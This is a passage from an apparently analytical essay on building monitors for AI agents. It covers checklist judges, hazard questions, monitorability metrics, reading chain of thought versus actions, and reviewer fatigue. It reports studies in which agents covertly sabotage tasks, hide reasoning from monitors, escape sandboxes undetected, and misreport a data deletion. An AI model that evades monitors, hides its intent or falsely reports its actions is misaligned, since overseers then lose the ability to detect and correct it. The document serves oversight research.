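Asking for evidence reduced misses for all four models but increased false alarms for three of them. Because half the responses are harmless, the average of the two rates is the share of wrong verdicts. That share rose from about 26% to 33% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also rose for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompt changes mainly move a monitor along the trade-off between misses and false alarms. A company could get much the same result by lowering its threshold.

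Two details of the evidence prompt weaken this result as an argument against prescribed steps. First, the monitor gives its verdict before it quotes the evidence, so unless the model reasons natively, it is justifying a decision it has already made. Apollo Research's prompt puts the evidence before the verdict. Second, the evidence prompt asks for both misbehaviour and "misbehavior-driven features", which may encourage the monitor to flag more. The result still shows that a monitor can find a quotation to support a false alarm.

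Training a monitor on known hazards has a different drawback, which is that the monitor can become worse at catching other hazards. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on new examples fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. A list of hazards in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it may not raise the miss rate on other hazards this much.

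### Mixed results for checklist judges

Experiments on judges have tested checklists more directly, and the results are mixed. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) compared judges that wrote a chain of thought with judges that answered yes-or-no questions generated by GPT-4o. They used eight models and six kinds of checklist, and also tried applying a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed.

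This selective use brought significant improvements in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist when judges had to pick the better of two answers, but no significant improvements when they scored single answers. No kind of checklist was consistently best. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

Newer studies of rubrics support the same conclusion. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria did not consistently improve judges' agreement with human graders. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified the wording of rubrics without using human labels. Judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase. A structured monitor could similarly become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

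*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the results vary. The researchers created 12 simulated cloud systems with known security problems. An agent's job is to inspect a system and report the problems, and a judge compares the report with a full inventory. The report passes only if the judge answers yes to every check. Each system had two correct reports and four with a planted flaw, such as a missed or invented problem.

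| Checks | Flawed reports caught | Correct reports wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 written by hand | 52.1% | 4.2% |
| 4 written by hand | 74.0% | 4.2% |
| 6 written by hand | 100% | 4.2% |
| 12 written by a model | 100% | 95.8% |

In the first three rows, each pair of extra questions raised recall without adding false alarms, as a useful procedure should. This was an easy case because the person who wrote the checks knew which flaws to expect. The checks the model wrote failed almost every correct report, mostly because they required things the task hadn't asked for, such as advice on fixing a problem. Switching the judge among three current Claude models changed the pass rate for correct reports by only a few percentage points.

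Without a checklist, all three judges passed every correct report. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that omitted a planted problem, and the other two judges passed 75% and 83% of those reports. The free-form prompt did not include completeness as a criterion, which may explain these misses better than free reasoning does.

The same effect appeared on RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries that people had checked against source documents. A free-form judge caught 88.1% of unfaithful responses, with a false alarm rate of 19.4%. Three generic checks raised these rates to 92.5% and 22.5%, and ten raised them to 95.0% and 58.8%. The seven extra checks therefore caught few additional problems but more than doubled the false alarms. This happens because a single "no" fails a response, so each check is another chance to fail a good one, rather than because attention fades over a long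 list.

The earlier false alarm estimates for monitors may have been too pessimistic because they assumed that mistakes were independent. In the cloud reports, however, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks, which relies on the same assumption, predicted the overall pass rate to within two percentage points.

A company can also change how it combines the answers. On RAGTruth, when the same ten checks were written as one paragraph and the judge gave a single verdict, it failed 25% of faithful responses instead of 58.8%. For a poor set of checks on the cloud reports, allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. A safety monitor can't always allow one "no", because a "no" to the question about a backup may be the only sign of a serious problem.

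### Choosing which questions to keep

Asgari and colleagues offer a way to find out which checks are useful. When *k* checks fail a report, each gets 1/*k* of the credit if the report is flawed, or 1/*k* of the blame if it is correct. If questions about backup and approval both flag a bad deletion, each gets half the credit, and the company could drop either one and still catch the deletion. If only the backup question flags it, that question gets full credit and the company has to keep it.

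The method depends on labelled examples. A question about a rare disaster gets no credit if the disaster never occurs in the test set, even if it is the most important question on the list.

Letting a model revise the list of checks is risky. Over repeated rounds of self-review, models deleted 186 checks, including 78 that had each caught a flawed report no other check caught. Only two of the deleted checks had ever failed a correct report. But a model that could only delete or merge checks did no harm on the cloud reports, so the harm came mostly from letting models add and rewrite checks.

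Self-review removed open questions especially often. For each system, Asgari and colleagues added to the inventory a real security problem that the people who wrote the checks had not seen, and tested whether judges would fail a report that omitted it. Judges using the six hand-written checks caught none of the 12 omissions. With an added open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, they caught all 12. When Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the longer checklist, it removed the open question from nearly every version, calling one "vague", and the share of omissions caught fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

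This is good evidence for keeping an open question in a monitor's question bank, although a monitor would rarely have a complete inventory like the one these judges used.

### Listing what the agent did or what it should have done

A procedure can also make a judge worse if it directs the judge to the wrong list of claims. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. Some judges listed the claims in the candidate and checked each against the reference. Others listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the candidate covered them. A third group used a rubric to give one overall judgement.

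On one set of questions, the incomplete candidates contained only half of the reference's answers. The judges recognised this share of them as incomplete:

| Judge model | Listing the candidate's claims | One overall judgement | Listing the reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

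Listing the candidate's claims was worse than using no list. A judge could confirm every claim in an incomplete answer and never consider what was missing. Explicitly telling the judge to check for completeness did not close the gap with the overall judgement. The result fits what Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes.

In a monitor, a list of what the agent did, like the inventory in Apollo Research's prompt, corresponds to the candidate's claims. The reference corresponds to a list of what the agent should have done, which a written HAZOP intent or an STPA table of control actions could supply. This is probably the best argument for using hazard analysis in a monitor, although Zhang tested short factual answers, not agents. When the fault was a false claim rather than an omission, listing the candidate's claims worked at least as well as an overall judgement.

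As with the clinical notes, checking against a list of expected content can also be too strict. When Zhang tested full answers written by language models, judges that listed the reference's claims accepted only 16% to 38% of the answers as complete, though some answers probably did leave things out. Zhang also labelled 60 examples by hand, accepting answers that were correct but not exhaustive. On these examples, the judges that listed claims did slightly worse than the others.

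## What reading the agent's own reasoning adds

A monitor with a good list of questions still needs evidence to answer them, and companies disagree about whether that evidence should include the agent's chain of thought. Anthropic withholds the chain of thought from auto mode's monitor. OpenAI includes it when monitoring GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

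### Intent in the reasoning, omissions in the actions

Suppose the agent in the disk-space task wrote "Someone read this yesterday. Asking the owner could take a day, so I'll delete it now" before step 4, and "Calling these temporary files will avoid questions" before step 6. The commands and the report are unchanged, but the monitor now has evidence that the agent noticed the date, considered asking for approval, decided against it and meant to mislead the user. If the agent had instead written "This looks like old scratch data", the same six steps would look careless.

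| Fault | What the actions show | What the agent's reasoning could add |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent deleted a dataset that someone read yesterday | Whether it noticed the date |
| No backup | No copy command comes before the deletion | Whether it decided against a backup or never thought of one |
| No approval | The agent sent no request | Why it didn't ask |
| False report | The report doesn't match the deletion | Whether it knew the report was false |

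The reasoning can also give an earlier warning. If the agent writes down its plan at step 3, the monitor has a chance to protect the dataset before the agent writes a delete command.

But the reasoning may contain no clue. If the agent wrote only "This is the largest folder, so deleting it frees the most space", a monitor looking for suspicious thoughts would find none. The agent never mentions a backup because it never thought of one. A monitor that checks whether a backup came before the deletion would still find the fault. It would also catch an agent that writes "I'll back this up and then delete it" but runs the commands in the opposite order.

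*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) offers a way to express part of this. Let *X* be the request, *Z* the agent's chain of thought, *O* its actions and *Y* the fact that the monitor has to determine. The advantage of an ideal monitor that reads the actions over an ideal monitor that reads only the reasoning depends on

*I*(*Y*; *O* | *X*, *Z*)

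which is the information the actions give about *Y* beyond what the request and the reasoning already give. If only half of the agents that write "I'll make a backup first" go on to make one, the actions supply a full bit of information about the backup that the reasoning lacks. Swapping *O* and *Z* gives the information that the reasoning adds to the actions. This is large when *Y* is whether the agent knew its report was false.

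Neither quantity can be negative, so an ideal monitor would never do worse by reading more. Real monitors sometimes do.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. It depends on the monitor as well as the agent. If an agent reasons in French and the monitor can't read French, the agent is unmonitorable for that monitor. Under this definition, the chain of thought only has to let the monitor make the right prediction, even if it isn't a faithful account of the model's internal computation.

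Their score, g-mean², is recall multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging a random half of cases scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

Guan and colleagues rejected the F1 score because it changes with how common the problem is. A monitor that is right on 99% of problem cases and 99% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.99 when half the cases are problems, but only 0.66 when one in a hundred is. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both situations, so g-mean² can be used to compare agents that misbehave at different rates. But g-mean² can hide a difference that matters to a reviewer. A monitor with 95% recall and a 20% false alarm rate scores 0.76, the same as one with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, despite raising four times as many false alarms.

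The researchers built three kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input influenced the agent's answer | The prompt includes a hint that the answer is D |
| Process | Whether the agent used one of the known routes to a correct answer | A physics problem that needs one of a few theorems |
| Outcome-property | Whether the agent's output has some property | The agent passes the tests on an impossible coding task, so it must have cheated |

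Intervention tests need an adjustment because an agent might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it chooses that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, so Guan and colleagues give full marks for recall to a monitor that flags at least 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. In their example, the agent follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so the hint explains 94% of the hinted answers. The threshold is therefore lenient, because a monitor could get full marks while missing a quarter of the answers the hint caused.

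As the monitor, GPT-5 Thinking had middling scores when it read only the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer. Its scores were much higher when it read only the chain of thought, and generally highest when it read everything. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds a preliminary finding that asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the agent wrote before replying.

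These tests probably favour monitors that read the chain of thought. In intervention and process tests, the monitor has to work out why or how an agent reached its answer, which the agent's actions may not show. In the disk-space example, the actions would show whether the agent made a backup, but they might not show whether it knew that someone was using the dataset.

How useful the agent's reasoning is to a monitor, compared with its actions, depends on the task. In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026), a monitor that saw only tool calls did little better than chance on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one. It did noticeably better on CUA-SHADE-Arena, where low-level commands expose risky actions directly. The disk-space agent, with its delete command, seems closer to CUA-SHADE-Arena.

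In its tests, OpenAI also tells the monitor which property to look for. Like Apollo Research's severity test, these tests can't show whether a monitor would identify a hazard that nobody named.

### When more material lowers detection

A separate set of experiments gave less encouraging results for monitors that read everything. The three test environments covered long personal-assistant tasks (SHADE-Arena), machine-learning engineering (MLE-Sabotage) and single-step coding problems (BigCodeBench-Sabotage). In the malicious runs, the researchers gave the agent a harmful side task as well as its main one. They compared monitors that read the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, along with a two-stage design called extract-and-evaluate.

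Extract-and-evaluate, which does not give the monitor all of the agent's reasoning at once, worked best in seven of the eight pairings of a monitor model with an environment. Giving one monitor both the chain of thought and the actions worked best in the other pairing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitoring SHADE-Arena. Reading the actions alone was the worst option in five pairings and the best in none, so withholding the agent's reasoning was usually a mistake.

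The likely reason is that the agents often described the side task openly in their reasoning, sometimes in the words of their instructions, and the monitor mistook it for something the user had requested. This happened even though the monitor's input included the user's actual request. In the disk-space task, for example, an agent might write "The cleanup requires removing this folder", and the monitor might accept that as the user's wish.

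Longer reasoning also made monitoring harder. On subtle side tasks, a monitor that read only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought caught 61.7% of the sabotage when the agent's reasoning mode was off and 20.0% when it was on, with transcripts about ten times as long. This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Differences between the monitors may explain some of the conflict, since OpenAI used a strong one and filtering the input helped weaker monitors more. Also, with the best monitoring method for each agent, the reasoning agents were easier to monitor than their non-reasoning counterparts in all four comparisons. Longer reasoning seems to contain more evidence, but the monitor needs a better way to find it.

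### Extracting before judging

Extract-and-evaluate splits the monitor's work between two calls to a language model:

1. The extractor reads the chain of thought and the actions, reasons about how suspicious they are, and selects excerpts. It gives no score.
2. The evaluator reads only the excerpts and a description of the agent's main task, then scores how suspicious the run is.

On BigCodeBench-Sabotage, with GPT-4.1-mini used for both stages, this two-stage method caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the best single-stage method, at a false alarm rate of 1%. On subtle side tasks, the gain was 19.9 points. With the stronger GPT-4.1 as evaluator, the gains rose to 31.5 and 39 points, though part of that comes from the better model, which the single-stage monitors didn't use.

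The gains elsewhere were smaller or absent. In SHADE-Arena, the extractor often decided that the side task was harmless, or found a justification for it, and left out the most suspicious passages, which the evaluator could not recover. The researchers do not yet recommend the method for practical use, and they tested it with old models on trajectories of only 1,000 to 40,000 tokens.

A structured monitor that starts with an inventory already does a kind of extraction. But in Apollo Research's prompt, the inventory and the score come from the same call, so the agent's justifications are still in the input when the monitor chooses a score. A company could move the scoring to a second call that receives only the inventory, the user's request and the rules.

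The hazard questions might also fix the problem in SHADE-Arena. An extractor told to select suspicious passages has to judge the run before choosing any. If it is told instead to quote every deletion and any earlier backup of the same data, it has much less to judge. Nobody seems to have tried this. Because an extractor can't quote a backup that doesn't exist, it would have to report "no earlier backup found", and the evaluator would have to trust that answer unless software checked it against the tool calls. Like a question bank, the extractor's instructions would also need an open item, to quote anything else that looks dangerous.

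The second call need not cost much. If the trajectory and questions total 51,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, and the excerpts and rules total 2,000, an evaluator of the same size adds about 4% to the input cost. An evaluator that costs ten times as much per token adds about 40%.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The agent has to need a chain of thought for complex reasoning, and that chain of thought has to be in readable language and reflect the agent's actual reasoning. The monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and the chain of thought has to improve on what the monitor could learn from actions alone. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published only some of the measurements needed to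 track these conditions.

The first condition fails for simple misbehaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents lacked tools or information they needed, and some claimed to have finished the task or hid that they couldn't do it. Guan and colleagues found cases in this test that really were unmonitorable, probably because an agent can tell a simple lie without working it out in writing first. "Removed temporary files" is also a very simple lie, so a monitor should compare a report like this with the deletion command, whatever the agent's reasoning contains.

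*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitors can fail even when the model needs its chain of thought to reach its answer.

A chain of thought may also contain false statements about the world. Anthropic investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A monitor that accepted this reasoning as true might have treated a real attack as an exercise. An inventory should therefore keep the agent's claims, such as "I made a backup", separate from tool results that provide evidence for them, such as a successful copy command.

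The written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that monitors reading the chain of thought did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when the chains of thought were longer, but it remained in a few tests.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports a wider decline, based on pre-release tests of models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One of these is models' need to reason in writing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings,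 without written working Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which is still far more thought than deleting a folder without a backup takes.

Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied both abilities at OpenAI. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

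A monitor that reads only an agent's actions can also miss escapes. UK AISI had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the least protected version of the sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Claude Mythos 5.2 was tested with its safeguards off, but it still refused in 64% of all runs, so the undetected escapes were about 16% of the total. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex operations.

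### Where the misses differ

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning should tend to miss steps the agent never thought about and acts too simple to need planning, while one that checks actions against a set of questions should tend to miss bad intent behind ordinary-looking work and any harm the questions don't cover. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that deliberately does poor work on safety research. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions would struggle to tell this from a lack of ability.

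UK AISI gave models partly completed work in which sabotage was already under way. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after earlier reasoning about it, its reasoning and output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models. UK AISI compares reasoning with output to find models that reason about sabotage but present their work as harmless, which a monitor reading only the output could miss.

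A model's reasoning can also hide an influence that its answer reveals. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model diagnoses a patient who has offered an opinion about the illness. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor through its reasoning, which often hid the patient's influence behind what looked like an independent rationale. But it was easier to monitor through its final answers, which cited the patient's opinion more often. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in a small model that processes text by running it through the same layers repeatedly. With more repetitions, some of its answers no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced them, while its reasoning still did. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

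An agent's actions also seem to be more reliable evidence than its reasoning when it has a reason to hide something. In OpenAI's tests with agents instructed to hide sabotage, monitors with access to the agents' actions detected much more of it than monitors given only their reasoning.

The best case for a question list comes from OpenAI's test of whether agents get a user's consent before certain actions. A monitor reading GPT-5.6 Sol's actions missed two violations because it misjudged whether approval had come before the agent ran its code and which actions needed approval. The question "When the agent gave the command, had the owner already approved it?" targets this kind of error. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning had a different problem, because some approvals came in later user messages that it never received. The two missed violations are very little evidence, but they are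 the type of error that control-action analysis is meant to prevent.

How much a company gains from using both monitors depends on how often they miss the same problems. If each catches 80% of problems, together they catch 96% if their misses are independent, but still only 80% if they miss the same cases. None of these studies reports how many problems each monitor caught that the other missed, so the true figure could be anywhere in that range. Using both also increases false alarms. Two monitors with independent 5% false alarm rates would together flag 9.75% of harmless trajectories. OpenAI's results for Astra are a reason for caution. Astra's actions became easier to monitor, but a monitor reading everything generally did worse than with Sol, so the better evidence from actions did not make up for the evidence lost from the reasoning.

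If a company uses both, the results on information access favour two separate monitors over one that reads everything. The first would answer the hazard questions from the request, the rules, the tool calls and their results. The second would read the agent's reasoning for intent, and could add a flag but never cancel one. It could therefore flag a written plan to mislead the user, but the agent's written claim that the owner wouldn't mind would not excuse the deletion.

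The second monitor would need to avoid flagging ideas that the agent considers and then drops. An agent that writes "I could skip the approval, but the rules require it" has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's monitor raised similar false alarms on coding tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned, in its reasoning, shortcuts that it had tried and then undone. Checking the agent's actions for the shortcut before raising a flag would remove many of these false alarms, but that check can't clear an agent whose only fault is its intent.

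## Whether long checklists dull attention

A monitor that works through a list of hazard questions could get worse as the list grows. Critics of checklists have long made this argument about people. They say that someone who has to answer 50 questions about every job soon starts writing "done" or "not applicable" out of habit, without examining the job. A manager who sees the finished form then wrongly assumes that somebody considered all 50 dangers. A danger that isn't on the list may get less thought than it would have with no list, because people feel they have finished once they answer the last question.

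This decline into routine box-ticking is usually called checklist fatigue. If it affects monitors too, adding hazard questions could lower recall while making the record look more thorough. In the disk-space case, the monitor would write "backup: yes" without looking for a backup.

### Surgery, cockpits and HAZOP meetings

The best-known evidence about people comes from operating theatres. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities. It compares about 3,700 patients before the change with about 4,000 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

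*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered 101 hospitals that had adopted checklists. Across more than 200,000 procedures, the adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

One explanation, which Leape proposed in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial on the Ontario study, is that staff probably ticked the boxes without really using the checklist, although hospitals reported high compliance. Patients in Ontario were also at lower risk to begin with, so a checklist could help them less. The eight-hospital study had no control group, so other changes may account for some of its gain. The length of the list probably doesn't explain the difference, because hospitals in both studies used short ones.

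Degani and Wiener (1993), in *Cockpit Checklists*, observed airline crews, interviewed pilots and studied accident reports. Some pilots ran through items from memory or called out several at once. Others saw what they expected to see, and answered that a switch was set because it usually was. Degani and Wiener recommended splitting long checklists into shorter ones, putting the most critical items near the start, and having pilots state the actual setting instead of replying "checked".

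People also fill in forms badly when they have plenty of time. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the 23-question checklists that researchers submitted with 3,214 papers at a language-processing conference. Researchers who answered "no" to a question often had to explain why, but those who answered "not applicable" did not. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations were empty, very brief or otherwise poor. At least 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers. However, these researchers had little reason to care about the form, unlike pilots, whose lives may depend on their answers.

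The evidence on HAZOP teams is thinner. Rushton and colleagues warned that repetition makes the work tedious, and one of the teams MacGregor studied listed fewer causes for later nodes. Turner timed a two-day HAZOP of a North Sea platform line by line and scored how much each worksheet entry contributed. The team made entries faster as the study went on, but the value per hour stayed fairly steady, so later entries contributed less on average. Of the 201 entries, 35% either referred back to an earlier entry or recorded that the team found no hazard.

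That pattern fits either a tired team or one that has already discussed most of the recurring problems and can refer back to them. Turner found no visible effect of long days. In another study, which lasted eight days, sessions got shorter in the second week, and he suggests the team was either tiring or comfortable with its progress.

### How many questions a model can handle

If a company runs each check as a fresh call, a language model monitor reads its ten-thousandth trajectory in the same state as its first. The part of the critique about frequent use therefore doesn't apply to the monitor, though it still applies to the people who read its flags. Within a single call, a long list could still lead the monitor to skip some questions, give empty answers to others, or overlook hazards that the list leaves out.

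Researchers have measured the first problem mostly with writing tasks. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models 10 to 160 rules for a short essay, such as including one word, avoiding another or using a set number of paragraphs. A program checked every rule. Once there were 80 rules, almost no essay from any model followed them all.

This sounds worse than it is, because one broken rule among 80 spoils the essay. If failures are independent and a model obeys each of *n* rules with probability *p*, it obeys them all with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. Working backwards from the results for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the compliance per rule:

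| Rules | Essays that obeyed every rule | Implied compliance per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | Cannot be calculated |

By this estimate, the model does become less reliable on each item as the list grows, but most of the drop in how often it gets every item right comes from multiplying the per-item success rates together. A monitor with the same accuracy per item would get one or two of 40 questions wrong.

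Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found a similar pattern with 15 models and up to 12 harder rules, such as never using a certain letter. Each added rule cut the average pass rate per rule to about 92% of its previous level. The best model, GPT-5.5, obeyed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Having the models plan before writing made no difference, and they could follow only one or two more rules when allowed to correct their work or try five times.

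Other tests have found much higher limits. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 listed words, and the best included 68% of them. When Arize repeated the test in 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, newer models included all 500. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. Arize sells tools for monitoring language models, but its method was simple and it reproduced the old results on three of the original models.

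The limits differ because some rules constrain more of the text than others. A model can insert one more word without disturbing the rest of a report, but a rule about paragraph length constrains every sentence. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to avoid this difficulty by using only rules that replace one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, could follow 37 or 38 such rules before its accuracy fell below 95%.

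Hazard questions are probably more like the listed words, since the answer about a backup doesn't interfere with the answer about approval. But unlike finding a word in a list, answering them takes judgement.

Two studies tested judgement directly by comparing judges that assessed a whole list of criteria in one call with judges that assessed one criterion per call. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that separate calls raised balanced accuracy from 70% to 82% for GPT-4.1 and from 70% to 77% for Qwen2.5-32B, when both models wrote out their reasoning. However, the test's design favoured separate calls, because the researchers built it from criteria on which models had disagreed when judging whole lists, and took many of the reference answers from models that had judged each criterion separately.

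Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used human labels and three newer, low-cost models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They made 27 comparisons on essays, chatbot replies and other short texts. Separate calls did significantly better in two comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other 23 either showed no meaningful difference or had too little data to tell.

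Current models seem to lose little by answering up to about ten questions at once. That range includes the shortened HAZOP's 7 questions about the final report, but not the full list of 21 or a bank of 50.

The number of things to check may matter as much as the number of questions. If an agent has deleted 200 folders, a single question about backups requires 200 checks. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave models many items to process in one call, such as film reviews to classify (*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*). Accuracy fell slightly at 20 to 100 items and collapsed on larger sets.

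### Empty answers and unlisted hazards

Models do not seem to overuse "not applicable" the way people do. The model judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested could decline to assess a criterion, but did so only 12 to 36 times in about 5,000 judgements, whether they were given one criterion or the whole list. In the hazard-analysis tool described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots and marked none "not applicable".

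The greater danger seems to be that a checker marks an item "yes" without enough evidence. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compared how people and language models filled in a checklist on the quality of research papers. On whether a paper gave information about the distribution of its variables, language models often answered "true" when the paper reported minimal descriptive statistics, while human raters wanted evidence that the researchers had tested or justified their assumptions. Language models also accepted a paper that reported group sizes for some of its statistical models, without checking whether it reported them for all.

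A monitor could make the same mistake about approval. If an agent deletes three shared folders but has permission to delete only one, a monitor asked "Did the owner approve the deletion?" might answer "yes". Kutomanov's survey of earlier work includes a case in which a model acting as judge found that 66% of answers followed all ten of their instructions. A program that checked the same requirement found that only 21% did.

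A model can do this on the first question of the first trajectory, so fatigue doesn't explain it. Rewording the question helps in some cases. Several items in the paper-quality checklist were split so that partial and complete reporting had separate answers. The equivalent for a monitor would be to ask it for the approval of each deleted folder by name.

The third problem, anchoring, is the hardest to measure, because a test needs hazards that the list's authors didn't foresee. Asgari and colleagues came closest to measuring it. In their study, judges using six hand-written checks passed every report that omitted an unforeseen security problem. But judges without a list also missed most omissions of ordinary planted problems, so this doesn't show that the judges would have done better without the checks.

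Apollo Research found that prescribed steps did worse than free reasoning on failures to follow instructions, but not on the other four types of failure. This may be a sign of anchoring.

People may be less likely than language models to overlook omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians reviewing clinical notes caught omissions about as often as other errors, while language models were much worse at catching omissions. A list of expected facts therefore gives a model information that an experienced reviewer may already have in mind.

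### What 50 questions do to the people who get the flags

Suppose a monitor asks 50 questions about every trajectory, each with a 1% chance of a mistaken flag, and any flag raises an alarm. If the mistakes are independent, the share of harmless trajectories it flags is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%

Of the 1,000 trajectories in the first example, 980 are harmless, so reviewers would receive about 387 false alarms. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the company would need to cut each question's error rate to about 0.1%.

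Correlation between the mistakes lowers the number of false alarms but makes each one look more serious. In every row of the next table, the average chance of a mistaken flag is still 1% per question:

| When the mistakes occur | Harmless trajectories flagged | Mistaken flags on each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39% | 1.3 |
| Only on the most confusing tenth of trajectories, at 10% per question | 10% | 5 |
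| On all 50 questions at once | 1% | 50 |

In the middle row, the reviewer gets a quarter as many alarms, but each comes with five flags, all of them wrong. A reviewer who treats five flags as stronger evidence than one would be misled.

The little evidence available is closer to the first row. Vasileva found an average correlation of only 0.07 between a model's failures on different rules, and in Asgari and colleagues' cloud reports, the combined pass rate was almost exactly what independence would predict. Errors on hazard questions about the same event may be more correlated. For example, a monitor that mistakes a scratch folder for live data could get the questions about target, backup and approval all wrong.

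Asking a second model to confirm each flag may help less than it seems, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors that Jev, a specialised classifier, had made with the most confidence. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time.

All these alarms reach people who do tire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as "oversight saturation": repeated requests for approval wear down scrutiny until approving becomes a reflex. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect for guards that send a coding agent's risky actions to a person. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews and then declines. At review number *n*, the chance of recognising a dangerous action is

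*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

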